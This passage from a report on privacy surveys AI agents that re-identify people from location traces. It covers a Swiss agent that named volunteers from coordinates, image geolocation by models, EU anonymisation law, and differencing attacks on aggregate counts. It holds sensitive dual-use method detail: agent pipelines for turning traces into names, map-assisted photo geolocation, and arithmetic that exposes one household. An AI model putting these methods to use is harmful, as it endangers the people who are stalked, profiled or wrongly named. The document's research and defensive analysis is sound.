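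The researchers' main data came from 3,376 users of Foursquare, an app on which people announced their visits to venues, in New York and Tokyo in 2012 and 2013. The app recorded the venue, so the researchers knew the right answer for every visit. They moved each location by a random distance of up to 100 metres, to imitate a phone's imprecise location readings, and trained a program to sort the places into 12 categories. The program used the mix of businesses and institutions nearby, with their distances, and the timing of visits: the hour, whether it was a weekend, how often the person came and roughly how long they stayed.

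| Clues used, with locations blurred by up to 100 m | Places in the right category |
|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 15.9% |
| Visit times only | 34.4% |
| Category of the nearest listed place | 45.9% |
| Mix of places nearby | 58.0% |
| Mix of places nearby and visit times | 61.6% |

The surroundings can help identify the type of place visited even when the exact building is uncertain, because similar places cluster. A point on a street full of restaurants probably marks a restaurant visit. The time of a visit helps distinguish places on the same street, such as a café and a nightclub.

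Accuracy falls as the coordinates are blurred, but it stays above the level of guessing. In New York, the program was right for 59% of places with 100 metres of blurring and 50% with 200 metres. Beyond about a kilometre, the coordinates added almost nothing. Blurring the coordinates doesn't change the visit times, which alone gave 30% accuracy in New York and 39% in Tokyo.

The researchers then combined each person's visits into a profile, such as half dining, a quarter shops and a quarter nightlife. A profile can be accurate even when many of the individual labels are wrong. For example, if each of ten evenings could have been spent at a bar or a restaurant, the program can divide them between the two, and the overall mix may be about right. With locations blurred by 100 metres, a person's true profile was among the five closest matches in 40% of cases, compared with 0.3% for guessing. This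 success rate fell much faster with blurring than the accuracy of the place categories did, and Wiedemann and colleagues suggest that blurring by about 200 metres makes the risk from such profiles negligible. Krumm needed far more distortion to hide a home, to which a person returns every night.

Adjusting the blurring to the density of businesses made it slightly less protective. The researchers moved points further in areas with few businesses and less in crowded ones, so that every blurred circle contained at least 16 listed places. At the same average distance of 200 metres, the program's accuracy rose from 49% to 52%. The protection lost in crowded areas, where most of the visits were, seems to have outweighed the protection gained elsewhere.

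Foursquare data probably makes the method look more accurate than it would be on real tracks. Every Foursquare visit was to a listed venue and the user had chosen to announce it, whereas a real track includes friends' houses, car parks and waits at the roadside. The researchers repeated the test on people in Switzerland whose phones had tracked them for two to three months, using five broad categories such as work, sport and leisure. The program was right 62% of the time, compared with 37% for a random guess. Most of the improvement came from the visit times, so blurring the coordinates made little difference. The true profile was among the five closest in only about 6% of cases.

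The program also had to train on visits whose purpose was known, but its accuracy dropped by only about 5% in parts of a city that it had not trained on. A language agent could probably skip that training, since the model already has general knowledge of when people go to bars, schools and churches, and a mapping tool can list the places nearby.

To infer a sensitive trait such as an illness or a religion, a searcher needs a specific place and a pattern of visits that fits it, not just broad categories. Four hours beside a dialysis clinic on three mornings a week would suggest kidney disease much more strongly than a single stop would. But a part-time nurse at the clinic, or a relative who drives a patient there and waits, might leave the same track.

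## The Swiss experiment: an agent that turns coordinates into names

Krumm's program took the nearest name in a phone directory. A human investigator would have kept looking, perhaps on the website of a likely employer. In June 2026, Thees and colleagues at the University of Applied Sciences and Arts Northwestern Switzerland published a test of an agent that does this. It correctly named 18 of 43 people from simulated location traces, at an average cost of $2.24 per attempt.

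### The participants and their traces

All 43 participants were recruited in Switzerland and agreed to let the researchers try to identify them. They gave their names, home addresses and, if they had one, a work address. It was a convenience sample, but the researchers did not screen people for how easy they were to find online. Twenty-one lived in single-household buildings, and 22 shared a building with other households. Nineteen appeared in a public residential register, and 17 had their name and home address on another website. Company websites named 33 of them, and 32 had a LinkedIn profile.

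The researchers generated an artificial trace for each participant, consisting of three weeks of phone positions. These clustered around the person's real home in the mornings and evenings and around their real workplace during the day, with the scatter typical of phone data. They also added short leisure stops at invented places, deleted some points and put a few out of order. They modelled these flaws on a real data broker's file, which they examined without trying to identify anyone in it.

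The experiment assumes a searcher who has one device's trace without a name and can consult only free public sources. The researchers ruled out fake profiles and all other deception. They kept the participants' true details on a separate system that the agent could not reach. They had refined the agent on six other traces and changed nothing once the test began. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model that is no longer among the strongest.

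### From a cluster of points to a name

The agent works in three phases. In the spatial phase, it looks for where the phone is at night and on weekends, which is probably home, and where it is on weekdays, which is probably work. Krumm's rules relied on much the same habits.

In the address phase, the agent converts the home location into a street address and keeps the alternatives if its lookups return different results. It also lists organisations near the daytime location as possible employers, then checks what kind of building the home is in.

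In the identity phase, which Krumm's program lacked, the agent searches for named people who fit both the home and the workplace, ranks them, and looks for separate confirmation of the leading candidate.

Between these steps, the system checks whether the evidence is good enough to continue. If the address is too uncertain, the run ends before any search for a name. A candidate reaches the final step only if other evidence supports them. Later steps can add to earlier findings but can't revise them, which prevents the agent from changing the home address to fit a promising candidate. The agent also keeps a list of unresolved doubts, which appears with its final answer.

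Each run ends with the agent naming one person, narrowing the search to a household without choosing between its members, or reporting that it cannot identify anyone.

### What the building register contributes

The agent looks up the home in Switzerland's Federal Register of Buildings and Dwellings and uses the entry to limit how specific its answer can be. If the home is a single-family house, the agent can name a person. If it is in a small building with several flats, the agent can normally name only a household, unless the later evidence is unusually strong. If it is in a large block, or a building where nobody should be living, the agent may stop the search.

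Suppose, for example, that a phone is in a residential building at night and, during working hours, at a company that employs 1 in 100 local adults. A public directory lists some of the building's residents, and exactly one of them works at the company. The phone could still belong to an unlisted resident who also works at the company.

| | Detached house | Block of 40 flats |
|---|---|---|
| Adults living there | 2 | 80 |
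| Adults in the directory | 1 | 20 |
| Adults not in the directory | 1 | 60 |
| Unlisted adults expected to work at the company | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| Chance that the listed employee owns the phone | 99% | 63% |

The last row is 1 divided by the sum of 1 and the number above it. Without the workplace, the chance of naming the right person was 1 in 2 for the house and 1 in 80 for the block. Adding the workplace raises both chances greatly, but for the block it still leaves more than one chance in three of naming the wrong person. If only 1 adult in 1,000 worked at the company, the chance for the block would rise to 94%, which is unusually strong evidence and could justify a name.

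The example assumes that residents choose their jobs independently. That assumption would fail for a couple who met at work or a block that houses a hospital's nurses.

The researchers considered 25 participants identifiable, but only 21 people lived in single-household buildings, so at least four of the identifiable participants must have lived in buildings with several households. Sharing a building therefore makes a person harder to name, but it doesn't rule it out.

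The limit is also a rule the researchers wrote to avoid wrong names, and a less careful searcher could remove it. People in a large block are protected by having many neighbours who might own the phone. Thees and colleagues say that many other countries have similar registers. Without one, an agent would have to judge the type of building from less precise data.

### How often the agent was right

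The researchers searched the web by hand to decide how far each participant could be identified, then compared the agent's answers with their own.

| Researchers' judgement | Agent named a person | Agent found a household only | Agent identified nobody | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person identifiable | 18 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Household only | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Not identifiable | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
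| Total | 19 | 5 | 19 | 43 |

The agent named 18 of the 25 people it could have named, or 72%. Of the 19 names it gave, 18 were right. It correctly left 14 of the 16 unidentifiable people without a name or a household.

Most of the agent's failures came from caution or incomplete evidence. In two cases it named only the household although a full identification was possible. Both households were correct, so a searcher would have learned at least the person's surname. In two of the five cases where it identified nobody, it had found the right name but rejected it, either because it could not confirm the workplace or because the home seemed to be in a building with several flats. The right name therefore came up in at least 20 of the 25 cases. People with a larger online presence were easier to name, especially those in the public residential register.

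### The wrong name

The agent wrongly matched a candidate to one participant's home address, so it gave a name for someone who should have been impossible to identify. In another case, it inferred the wrong house number from the coordinates and chose the wrong household.

A wrong name can do more harm than no name. It attributes every movement in the trace to the wrong person, including any nights away from home or visits to a clinic. If an employer or a suspicious partner acts on it, the person who suffers may never have been in the data. That person would also struggle to disprove it, because the movements are real and a neighbour of the phone's owner may well use the same shops and station.

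In this test, 95% of the names the agent gave were right, but that share depends on how many people in the data are identifiable, which here was 25 of 43. If only 100 of 1,000 people in another dataset were identifiable and the agent again named 72% of them, it would produce 72 correct names. In the Swiss test, it gave a wrong name to 1 of the 18 people who were not identifiable. At that rate, it would also give wrong names to 50 of the other 900 people, so only 59% of its names would be right. The error rate is very uncertain because it rests on a single mistake, but a larger share of the names will be wrong wherever few people have much information about them online.

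### How far the results can be trusted

The 72% depends on the researchers' decisions about who was identifiable. A better searcher might have found more than 25 people identifiable, which would have lowered the agent's score. The lower figure, 42% (18 of 43), avoids this problem.

Both figures come from a small sample. The 95% confidence interval is about 51% to 88% for the first and 27% to 58% for the second. These intervals account for chance but not for how the researchers recruited volunteers. Three quarters of the participants appeared by name on a company website, probably a much higher share than in the general population, since few employers list their cleaners or warehouse staff. The results also depend on Swiss directories and registers, and a country that publishes less about its residents might give a lower figure.

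The agent attempted each case only once. Language models can act differently on a second attempt, so the agent might produce somewhat different names from the same 43 traces if run again. A searcher could run each trace several times and trust only the names that recur.

Real traces could be easier or harder for the agent than the simulated ones. A single program generated all the simulated traces, with points scattered around the exact home and workplace. Real positions can be noisier, which makes it harder to pick the right house. But the invented leisure stops gave the agent no useful clues, whereas a real trace might include a stop at a sports club that publishes its team lists.

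The experiment's biggest gap is that it didn't compare the agent with a simpler program. Nineteen participants were in the public residential register, so an ordinary script that found the home address and looked it up might have named a good number of them. The published results don't show whether the agent found many people whom a script would miss or only a few.

Thees and colleagues compare their 72% with Krumm's 5%, but Krumm's percentage counted every driver, including those with no directory entry. Counted the same way, the Swiss figure is 42%. Krumm also used real car tracks, a poor geocoder and no information about workplaces. The 33% that Krumm got from the drivers' true addresses is arguably the closer comparison, since the researchers built the Swiss traces around true addresses. Much of the apparent progress since 2007 could therefore come from cleaner data and better maps.

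Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment yet. The researchers withheld their code, prompts and simulated traces to prevent misuse, so another team would have to build its own version.

### Cost per target

The $2.24 is the average charge for using the model at list prices. Each run was unattended and took between about 12 and 29 minutes, with an average of 17. Running four at a time, the researchers finished all 43 within a day. The whole test cost about $96, or $5.35 per correct name including the failures.

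At that price, running the agent on all 12 million phones in the American broker file mentioned earlier would cost about $27 million. But few searchers would want to name everyone. Someone could first select the 100 phones recorded at a particular clinic, and trying to name their owners would cost $224 in total.

Searches on a much larger scale might run into obstacles that did not arise in the 43 cases. Many public directories limit automated access, and the researchers did not test how much this would slow the agent. They suggest that models running on a searcher's own computer could eventually reduce the cost further.

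They also did not time a human doing the same work. Their claim that the agent is much cheaper rests partly on an earlier study, in which language models inferred personal details from online posts at about one-hundredth of the cost of using people.

*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 1 December 2026) provides better evidence on this point. The researchers asked an agent and professional investigators the same intrusive questions about the families, relationships and locations of consenting volunteers. The agent matched the professionals at an eighteenth of the cost. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), puts the costs at $16 for the agent and nearly $300 for the investigators.

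The same agent also wrote long dossiers about volunteers, at around $100 each. Volunteers who read their own dossier rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average, according to 爱范儿, and gave a median estimate of 30 hours for a person to produce it. One dossier included a home address that the volunteer believed was not online anywhere. These results support the claim that agents have made this kind of searching far cheaper, but they don't confirm the Swiss success rate, because the task was to collect facts about a person, not to put a name to a trace. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* by Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), which reports an experiment on identifying people from their writing, also supports the claim about cost.

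### When cheaper identification changes the law's answer

How hard it is to identify someone matters legally as well as practically. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data and does not apply to anonymous data. Under Recital 26, a passage in the regulation's preamble, data about a person are anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to have and use the means to identify that person. The test takes account of the time and money needed and the technology available, so a file can stop being anonymous when identification becomes easier, even if nobody has changed the file.

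Thees and colleagues argue that their agent strengthens the case for treating location traces as personal data. This is less of a change than it sounds for the detailed traces that brokers sell. The researchers say such data were never properly anonymous, because removing names but leaving the movements intact only pseudonymises them. Pseudonymised data can still be linked to a person with additional information.

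The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, takes a similar view of detailed tracks in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026). In one example, an app company removes direct identifiers from its users' location data but keeps a 24-hour track for each user. If a track shows the same residential building every weeknight and the same commercial building every working day, the company can infer a home and work address, so the data fail one of the EDPB's three tests for anonymity. Failing a test doesn't automatically make the data personal, but the company must then examine whether someone could identify the user.

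Agents may matter more for data that were safe only because finding the right person took too long. The EDPB considers most known re-identification techniques cheap to run already. Collecting scattered information about the person can be expensive, but according to the draft, AI may reduce this cost too. If the risk of identification is no longer insignificant, data that used to be anonymous become personal again, and whoever processes them has to comply with the GDPR.

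The draft requires less for identification than the Swiss experiment did. A searcher only has to be able to distinguish someone from others and treat that person differently, even without a name. Identifying one person can also bring the whole dataset under the GDPR, unless its holder handles the personal and anonymous parts separately. Whether the agent's true success rate is 30% or 70% therefore hardly matters in deciding if the GDPR applies.

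Reliability does affect whether an inference counts as identification. In another of the EDPB's examples, someone infers the salaries of a large organisation's employees and gets one right, but can't tell which one. The board doesn't count this as a successful identification. Krumm's method had much the same weakness. The Swiss agent declined to name most of the people it could not identify, and 18 of its 19 names were right. Its checks on weak evidence prevented wrong names, but also made the remaining names reliable enough to count in law as identifications.

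### Whose ability to identify counts

The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EU's highest court confirmed this on 4 September 2025 in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the agency that deals with failing banks. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the agency invited comments from former shareholders and creditors. It pseudonymised some of the comments and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the people who wrote them.

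According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. Depending on the circumstances, pseudonymisation may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. The agency in the case still had to tell commenters who would receive their comments, because that duty arose when it collected the comments, and it knew then who had written them.

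A company that buys location traces without names might use this ruling to argue that the data are anonymous in its hands. The argument is strongest when only the seller has the key that connects records to people. With a detailed trace, withholding the key may do little to prevent identification, because the home address is in the data and the resident's name may be in a public directory. The ruling makes the recipient's ability to identify people more important, and an agent gives that ability to many recipients who lacked it.

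The court had already considered the skill of potential recipients in *OC v Commission*, a case about whether a press release identified the person it described. Press releases go to journalists, some of whom are trained investigators, so the court judged the text by what such readers could discover. As agents improve, it will be harder to assume that other readers can discover much less than these journalists can.

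The court has also held that a means of identification doesn't count if a legal ban makes its use unlikely in practice. Companies could therefore reasonably argue that their law-abiding customers won't name people from a location trace, since doing so would often break data protection law. The EDPB accepts that people generally follow the law, but it would drop that assumption given good evidence that a ban is poorly enforced or that people gain from breaking it. It also doesn't treat a promise in a contract as equivalent to a legal ban. The companies' argument is weaker because a search that costs two dollars and that nobody else sees is difficult to police.

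The guidelines are not final. The board invited comments until 30 October 2026, as Chatzitheodorou, in *It's all 'relative'*, notes.

The definition of personal data could still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, so that data that could identify someone would no longer necessarily count as personal. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, decided in October 2026 to keep the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not yet agreed on its position. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the package's privacy rules in its *Ranking* of the members' proposals. Until the institutions reach a deal, the current definition applies, and cheaper identification can bring more location data under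 it.

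## Photographs: inferring a location without coordinates

The Swiss agent started with coordinates and had to find a name. Someone searching from a photograph on social media often already knows from the account who the person is, and wants to find where they live or spend their time. Phones can store GPS coordinates in a photo's file, but deleting them doesn't remove the clues in the picture. Working out a location from those clues is called image geolocation. In 2019 a stalker in Japan found a singer's address with the help of a reflection in her eyes in a selfie.

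### Models against ordinary people

Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, tested whether general-purpose AI models can locate everyday pictures. For their dataset, DoxBench, they took 500 photographs with iPhones in and around six Californian cities. The photographs fall into six categories: private homes, selfies and other pictures of people in public places (two categories), selfies and other pictures of people at private homes (two more), and reflections in car bodies and glass.

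The study asked 13 models for the address in each picture and compared their answers with those of 268 people recruited online, who could search the web but had less than six months' experience of geolocation. A guess counted as precise if it was within 564 metres of the true location, the distance California's privacy law uses to define precise location data.

| | Pictures answered | Median error of those answers | Within 564 m (all pictures) |
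|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99% | 37 km | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17% |
| OpenAI o3 | 81% | 5.5 km | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6% |

The last column is the fairest comparison. GPT-4o has by far the smallest median error, but it answered only about one picture in eight, and those were probably the easy ones. Over all the pictures it did no better than the people.

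A circle with a radius of 564 metres covers one square kilometre, which can contain thousands of homes. *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test to 172 of the DoxBench pictures, counting only answers with the right street address or block. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got 12% to 13% right. The pictures were those with reflections and those of people in public places, so the result doesn't show how often a model can find a home address.

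On average, the share of precise guesses was 11 percentage points lower for pictures of homes than for pictures of people in public places, and about three points lower again when a person was also in the picture of the home. The researchers staged many of the scenes and deliberately included features such as house numbers and licence plates, so ordinary snapshots may be harder to locate. But a searcher doesn't always need the exact address because, as with Krumm's drivers, someone who knows roughly where to look and what to look for can search the streets in person.

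### More recent scores

*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores on 525 outdoor photographs from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and anything that directly gave the location away. Gemini-3-Flash placed 26% of the pictures within a kilometre of the correct location and 58% within 25 kilometres. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 17% and 48%. Processing each picture cost less than 20 cents.

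Both are small, cheap models, so the best current ones should do better. On the other hand, 319 of the pictures came from two older public collections that the models may have seen in training.

Accuracy also depends on how the searcher uses the model. When Shi and colleagues simply asked GPT-5-mini where a picture was taken, it placed under 8% of pictures within a kilometre of the true location. Web search raised this to 11%. They reached 17% by having the model list the clues before guessing, then narrow the location in stages from country to street.

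Scores also vary greatly with the kind of picture. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested 25 models on four sets of images. The models did poorly on generic street-level images but reached 61% accuracy on others.

### How a map narrows a district to a street

The clues that identify a region differ from those that identify a street. Shi and colleagues read the explanations that Gemini-3-Flash gave for its correct answers. When the model placed a picture within a kilometre of the true location, 69% of its explanations mentioned signs and 66% mentioned small street fixtures. When it came only within about 200 kilometres, three quarters mentioned plants and climate. In the DoxBench pictures of homes, common clues included architectural style, licence plates, street signs and rubbish-collection equipment. A model's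 explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but experiments with edited pictures also suggest that small clues such as signs matter a lot.

A model may recognise a district from its buildings and the language on its signs, but it is unlikely to remember where every shop is. It can look them up with a map search. Suppose a picture shows a branch of a bakery chain, a tram line and a school gate. The map lists nine branches in the district. Two are on a tram route, and only one of those is opposite a school, so the photographer must have been within sight of that branch. Each clue reduces the number of possible places, much as each known point reduced the number of matching traces in the phone records.

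Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), from Xiamen University and Alibaba's mapping company AMAP, measured the effect of such lookups in *Thinking with Map*. They gave a small open model one type of tool at a time and tested it on 2,500 street pictures from China.

| Tools available | Within 500 m | Within 750 km |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 60.1% |
| Zooming in on the picture | 1.5% | 53.6% |
| Web search | 1.8% | 49.7% |
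| Map search | 16.2% | 44.6% |

Map search made precise answers about 14 times as common, but it also put more guesses in the wrong part of the country, because a wrong search result can lead the model to a place with a similar name. After Ji and colleagues trained the model to use the map tools, it guessed the wrong part of the country less often than it had without map search. With four attempts per picture and a second model to choose among them, the trained model placed 22% of pictures within 500 metres of their true locations.

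The test suited map search particularly well because every picture was taken near a point of interest, such as a shop. A photograph of a back garden or a bedroom may show nothing that a map lists.

### What tools added in GEO-Detective

*GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent built on OpenAI's o3 that first rates how difficult a picture is to locate, then chooses its methods. It can crop the picture to the most informative parts, search the web for similar images, or reuse instructions that worked on earlier pictures. If the answer is incomplete or poorly supported, it tries another method.

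Across 1,000 Flickr photographs, the agent named the right city for about 30%, compared with 28% for o3 alone. It gained most on easy photographs, where accuracy rose from 58% to 63%. On moderately difficult ones, accuracy fell from 30% to 29%, partly because image searches return different places that look similar.

The agent also guessed more often than o3 alone. It gave no location for 23% of the 349 pictures rated difficult, compared with 46% for o3. It therefore answered about 81 more pictures, but got the country right for only 16 more and the city right for only seven more. Most of the extra answers therefore named the wrong country. The Swiss agent's checks for weak evidence were meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

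### Changing the clues before posting

Blurring a street sign before posting a picture may do little to hide where it was taken. Xu and colleagues tested this kind of protection on the 172 DoxBench pictures, using o3 to pick a clue that was both small and informative. The model could still use the other clues, and its accuracy in naming the city fell only from 29% to 24% when the chosen clue was blurred and to 25% when it was covered with a white patch.

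Their method, GeoCloak, gives the model misleading evidence instead. An image editor makes three versions of the picture, one with the clue removed, one with it replaced and one with a new clue added, such as a plaque from another city. GeoCloak then asks o3 to locate each version and keeps the one that o3 places furthest from its original guess. The researchers tested the chosen pictures on o3 and on seven models not used in the editing. Results for o3 and three of those seven are shown here.

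| Model | Right city: original | Right city: edited | Right street: original | Right street: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (used for the editing) | 28.6% | 9.4% | 13.4% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5 | 32.2% | 9.5% | 13.5% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 11.8% | 12.1% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 21.1% | 5.3% | 10.2% | 2.4% |

The protection carried over well to other models, probably because the edits change what the picture shows rather than exploit a quirk of one model. It worked less well on 600 street views from 60 cities, where Gemini 2.5 Pro still named the right city for 26% of the edited pictures, down from 67% of the originals.

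GeoShift, the method in *Not Where You Think*, makes several edits to a photograph that all point to the same false location. It first looks for a distant place with a similar climate, terrain and density of buildings, then changes small details to match that place. In one example, it edited a San Diego harbour scene to suggest Sydney by changing a ship's name, a flag and the wording on signs, and adding a faint watermark with a false location.

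The edits raised Gemini-3-Flash's median error from 9 kilometres to 1,156 and reduced the share of pictures it placed within a kilometre of their true location from 26% to 4%. Gemini-3-Flash had planned these edits, but they also worked against GPT-5-mini, whose share within a kilometre fell from 17% to 2%. When a smaller open model planned the edits, Gemini-3-Flash's median error rose only to 229 kilometres.

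### How a searcher might respond

A searcher who suspects editing can ask for several guesses. In a test by Shi and colleagues, at least one of Gemini-3-Flash's three guesses was within a kilometre of the true location for 9% of the edited pictures. In 65% of the cases where the protection failed, the model detected that the clues contradicted each other and rejected the false ones. Better models may do this more often. Some pictures also contained distinctive features that small edits could not disguise. Xu and colleagues did not test GeoCloak against a searcher who knew about the editing.

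People also post more than one picture of the same place. If GeoShift makes one photograph of a house look like it was taken in Sydney and the next like it was taken in Cape Town, the contradiction shows that they were edited. Shi and colleagues suggest using one false location for the whole set, but that would not cover pictures that friends post or that are already online.

A much simpler defence, a visible notice saying that geolocation was prohibited, had the largest effect on whether a model answered at all. When Zhang and colleagues added the notice to pictures, the share for which o3 gave no location rose from 33% to 94%, and the share for their agent rose from 21% to 84%. The notice does not falsify the scene, but it works only if the model obeys it, and someone trying to find the location may be able to crop it out.

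### What the picture loses

GeoCloak's edits are fairly hard to spot. Twenty volunteers judged 85% of the pictures it edited natural, compared with 98% of the originals. Another method, which alters pixels across the whole image, misled o3 about as well at city level, but the volunteers judged only 2% of those pictures natural.

The volunteers were asked about visible flaws and physical plausibility, so their ratings don't measure whether details such as signs are still accurate. GeoShift's pictures averaged 0.98 on an automatic measure of content similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, even though the edits were meant to make each picture appear to come from somewhere else. A false location may not matter in the background of a selfie, but it matters a great deal in a flat listing, a news photograph or a picture of a family holiday. The false location may also be a real neighbourhood, so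 an edit that misleads a stalker could send them towards somebody else.

Editing creates its own privacy risk because both methods, as tested, send the unedited picture to an AI company. GeoCloak does this to find the clues, and GeoShift does it to make the edits. Shi and colleagues propose running the whole process on the user's own device, or at least having an app warn the user that a picture is risky.

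### Journalism and stalking

Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, published *Nowhere to Hide?*, a report on the policy problems of image geolocation, in February 2026. It worked with researchers at three universities and received funding from the UK AI Security Institute. The group accepts that image geolocation can help investigative journalists and robotics developers, but warns of covert surveillance, doxxing (publishing someone's private details), discriminatory policing and particular threats to women. It also warns that people may become less willing to speak or protest if any photograph can reveal where they were.

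The strongest argument for keeping the capability is that it helps people verify pictures. Journalists and human rights investigators use geolocation to check whether a video of an air strike shows the town named in its caption. This was slow work, and a model that suggests a few candidate streets lets a small newsroom check more footage. The investigator can then compare the buildings in the video with satellite images, so a wrong suggestion wastes time but need not end up in the published story.

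A stalker can make the same request as an investigator, with the same kind of picture. AI companies could have their models name the country but withhold the street, which would protect most people at home, but investigators often need the street. A ban on locating private homes would also hinder investigators, because air strikes hit homes too. Either restriction would depend on how reliably models refuse such requests, and wouldn't stop someone running an open model such as the one Ji and colleagues used.

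Leaving protection to the person who posts the picture avoids this conflict, but it only works for people who know about the risk, and Privacy International believes most do not. It also does little for someone who appears in another person's photograph. The group is also concerned that social media companies could infer locations from the pictures people upload and make money from them. Deleting the GPS data before uploading would not prevent that. Editing the visual clues in the picture might, but the user's friends would see the altered picture too.

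## Diffix: refusing or altering risky queries

Many buyers of location data only need information about groups. A shop chain, for example, may want to know how many people pass a site, or a council how many use a park. A data holder can keep the individual location traces to itself and answer only questions about groups, but someone can combine several answers to work out a fact about one member.

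### Placer's connector and its minimum of 50

Placer's connector for Claude, ChatGPT and other agents works this way. An agent can ask how many people visited a shopping centre, what kinds of people they are and which other shops they use. The company's guide, *Placer Intelligence (Pi) MCP*, includes the example of asking which ZIP codes send the most tourists to a county. The agent sends a question of up to 8,000 characters in ordinary language instead of a database query. Placer's system, Pi, then finds the places, retrieves the data and writes a reply, usually within one to five minutes. Each analysis uses credits, and an account can run only three at once.

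Placer decides which accounts may use the connector and checks their permissions on every call. According to its *Privacy FAQ*, paying customers must belong to a business with a commercial interest in physical premises, and Placer doesn't sell access to police or advocacy groups. It also blocks reports on certain sites, including places of worship, schools, rehabilitation centres and women's health facilities.

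Elsewhere, the main protection is a minimum group size. Placer's *FAQs* say the company provides no data for any location with fewer than 50 unique devices. The connector's guide doesn't repeat that number, but the connector runs Placer's ordinary analyses, so the same minimum presumably applies. If so, the connector would not report a single visitor to a remote farmhouse.

### Two harmless counts that expose a household

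A hypothetical service releases only counts of 10 or more and has no blocked places. A customer asks how many residents of an area visited a certain clinic last month, and the answer is 41. The customer then asks the same question about the area without one house, and the answer is 40. Both counts are above the minimum, but the difference shows that exactly one person from that house went to the clinic. If only one person lives there, the customer knows who made the visit.

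This trick is known as differencing, and *QuerySnout* (Creţu, Cully and Houssiau, 2022) dates the theory behind it to 1979. Raising the minimum count doesn't stop it, since counts of 341 and 340 would both pass a minimum of 50. How finely customers can draw their areas matters more. The examples in Placer's guide use venues, chains, cities and ZIP codes, which are too coarse to leave out a single house. Placer also extrapolates its figures from a sample of devices, so a difference of one visitor wouldn't directly correspond to one person.

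The obvious response is query auditing, in which a program compares each new question with the ones it has already answered and refuses to answer if the combination would expose someone. It has to keep the earlier questions because the count of 40 is harmless by itself.

Checking pairs of questions isn't enough. Suppose the house stands between a north street and a south street, and the customer asks for three counts:

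- The house and the north street have 21 visitors.
- The house and the south street have 31 visitors.
- The two streets without the house have 50 visitors.

No two of these areas differ by just the house, but adding 21 and 31 counts the house twice and each street once. Subtracting 50 leaves 2, which is the house's one visitor counted twice.

After thousands of questions, the auditor must check whether any person is a visitor in every combination of visitors and non-visitors that fits all the answers, or in none. Creţu and colleagues note that this problem is co-NP-hard when the answers are counts, which means no known method is fast in every case.

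An auditor that keeps a separate record for each account won't detect two customers who each ask one of the clinic questions and then share the answers. A single record for all customers would detect them, but then one customer's questions would cause refusals for others. No record covers what a searcher knows from elsewhere. A neighbour who knows about the other 40 visitors needs only the count of 41, and so does someone who got the count of 40 from another data company.

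### When a refusal gives the answer away

Suppose the same service has reported that ten residents of a street made a total of 50 visits to the clinic. The customer now asks for the largest number of visits made by any one of them. The average is 5, so if the largest number is also 5, every resident must have made exactly 5 visits, and the auditor refuses to answer. If the largest number is 8, the customer can't work out how many visits each resident made, so the auditor answers. The customer can therefore infer from a refusal that each resident went exactly 5 times.

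Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a solution in 2005 called simulatable auditing. Their auditor decides whether to refuse a new question using only the questions so far and the answers it has already given, without looking at the true answer. The customer has the same information and could work out the decision in advance, so a refusal reveals nothing new.

In the street example, one possible answer would expose everyone, so this auditor always refuses, even when the true answer is a harmless 8. It also has more to compute, because it must check every possible answer, not just the true one. Later work extended the idea to more kinds of question. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014), for example, proposes a scheme that handles sums, largest and smallest values and measures of spread without leaking anything through refusals. None of these methods protects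 against customers who pool their answers or have outside knowledge.

A data holder can avoid refusals by answering every query and checking for breaches later. Shmatikov calls this offline auditing in the university lecture slides *Query Auditing*. It can show that a breach happened, but only after the customer has the answers.

### Rebuilding a database from blurred counts

A service can also add a small error to every answer. In 2003 Dinur and Nissim proved that small errors are not enough to protect the data if people can ask many questions.

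A database might hold one secret about each of n people, such as whether they visited a clinic. Suppose a searcher can name any group of people and receive the number of visitors in it, with an error of at most E. If E grows more slowly than √n, the searcher can recover almost every secret. This is computationally feasible because the number of questions needed grows only polynomially with n.

Suppose there are 10,000 people, so √n is 100, and the service's errors never exceed 3. The searcher asks about many random groups of around 5,000 people, then looks for a list of secrets that fits all the answers. If a list wrongly marks 500 people as visitors and 500 as non-visitors, its count for a random group would typically be off by about 16. Errors of up to 3 can't explain such a gap, so roughly two thirds of the questions rule the list out. After enough questions, only nearly correct lists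 remain.

None of these questions looks risky, because every group has thousands of members and no two groups differ by just one house. But the searcher needs to be able to choose almost any group, ask a great many questions and always get answers that are only slightly wrong. A service that reports only on ZIP codes and shopping centres offers far fewer groups to choose from.

### How Diffix blurs its answers

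Diffix sits between an analyst and a database and alters each answer before passing it on. Researchers at the company Aircloak and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems designed it to allow unlimited questions with little noise, a combination that Dinur and Nissim had shown to be dangerous. Aircloak reported working with Telefónica, DZ Bank and Cisco. *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) reports that Aircloak also said the French data protection authority had found that Diffix offered "GDPR-level anonymization".

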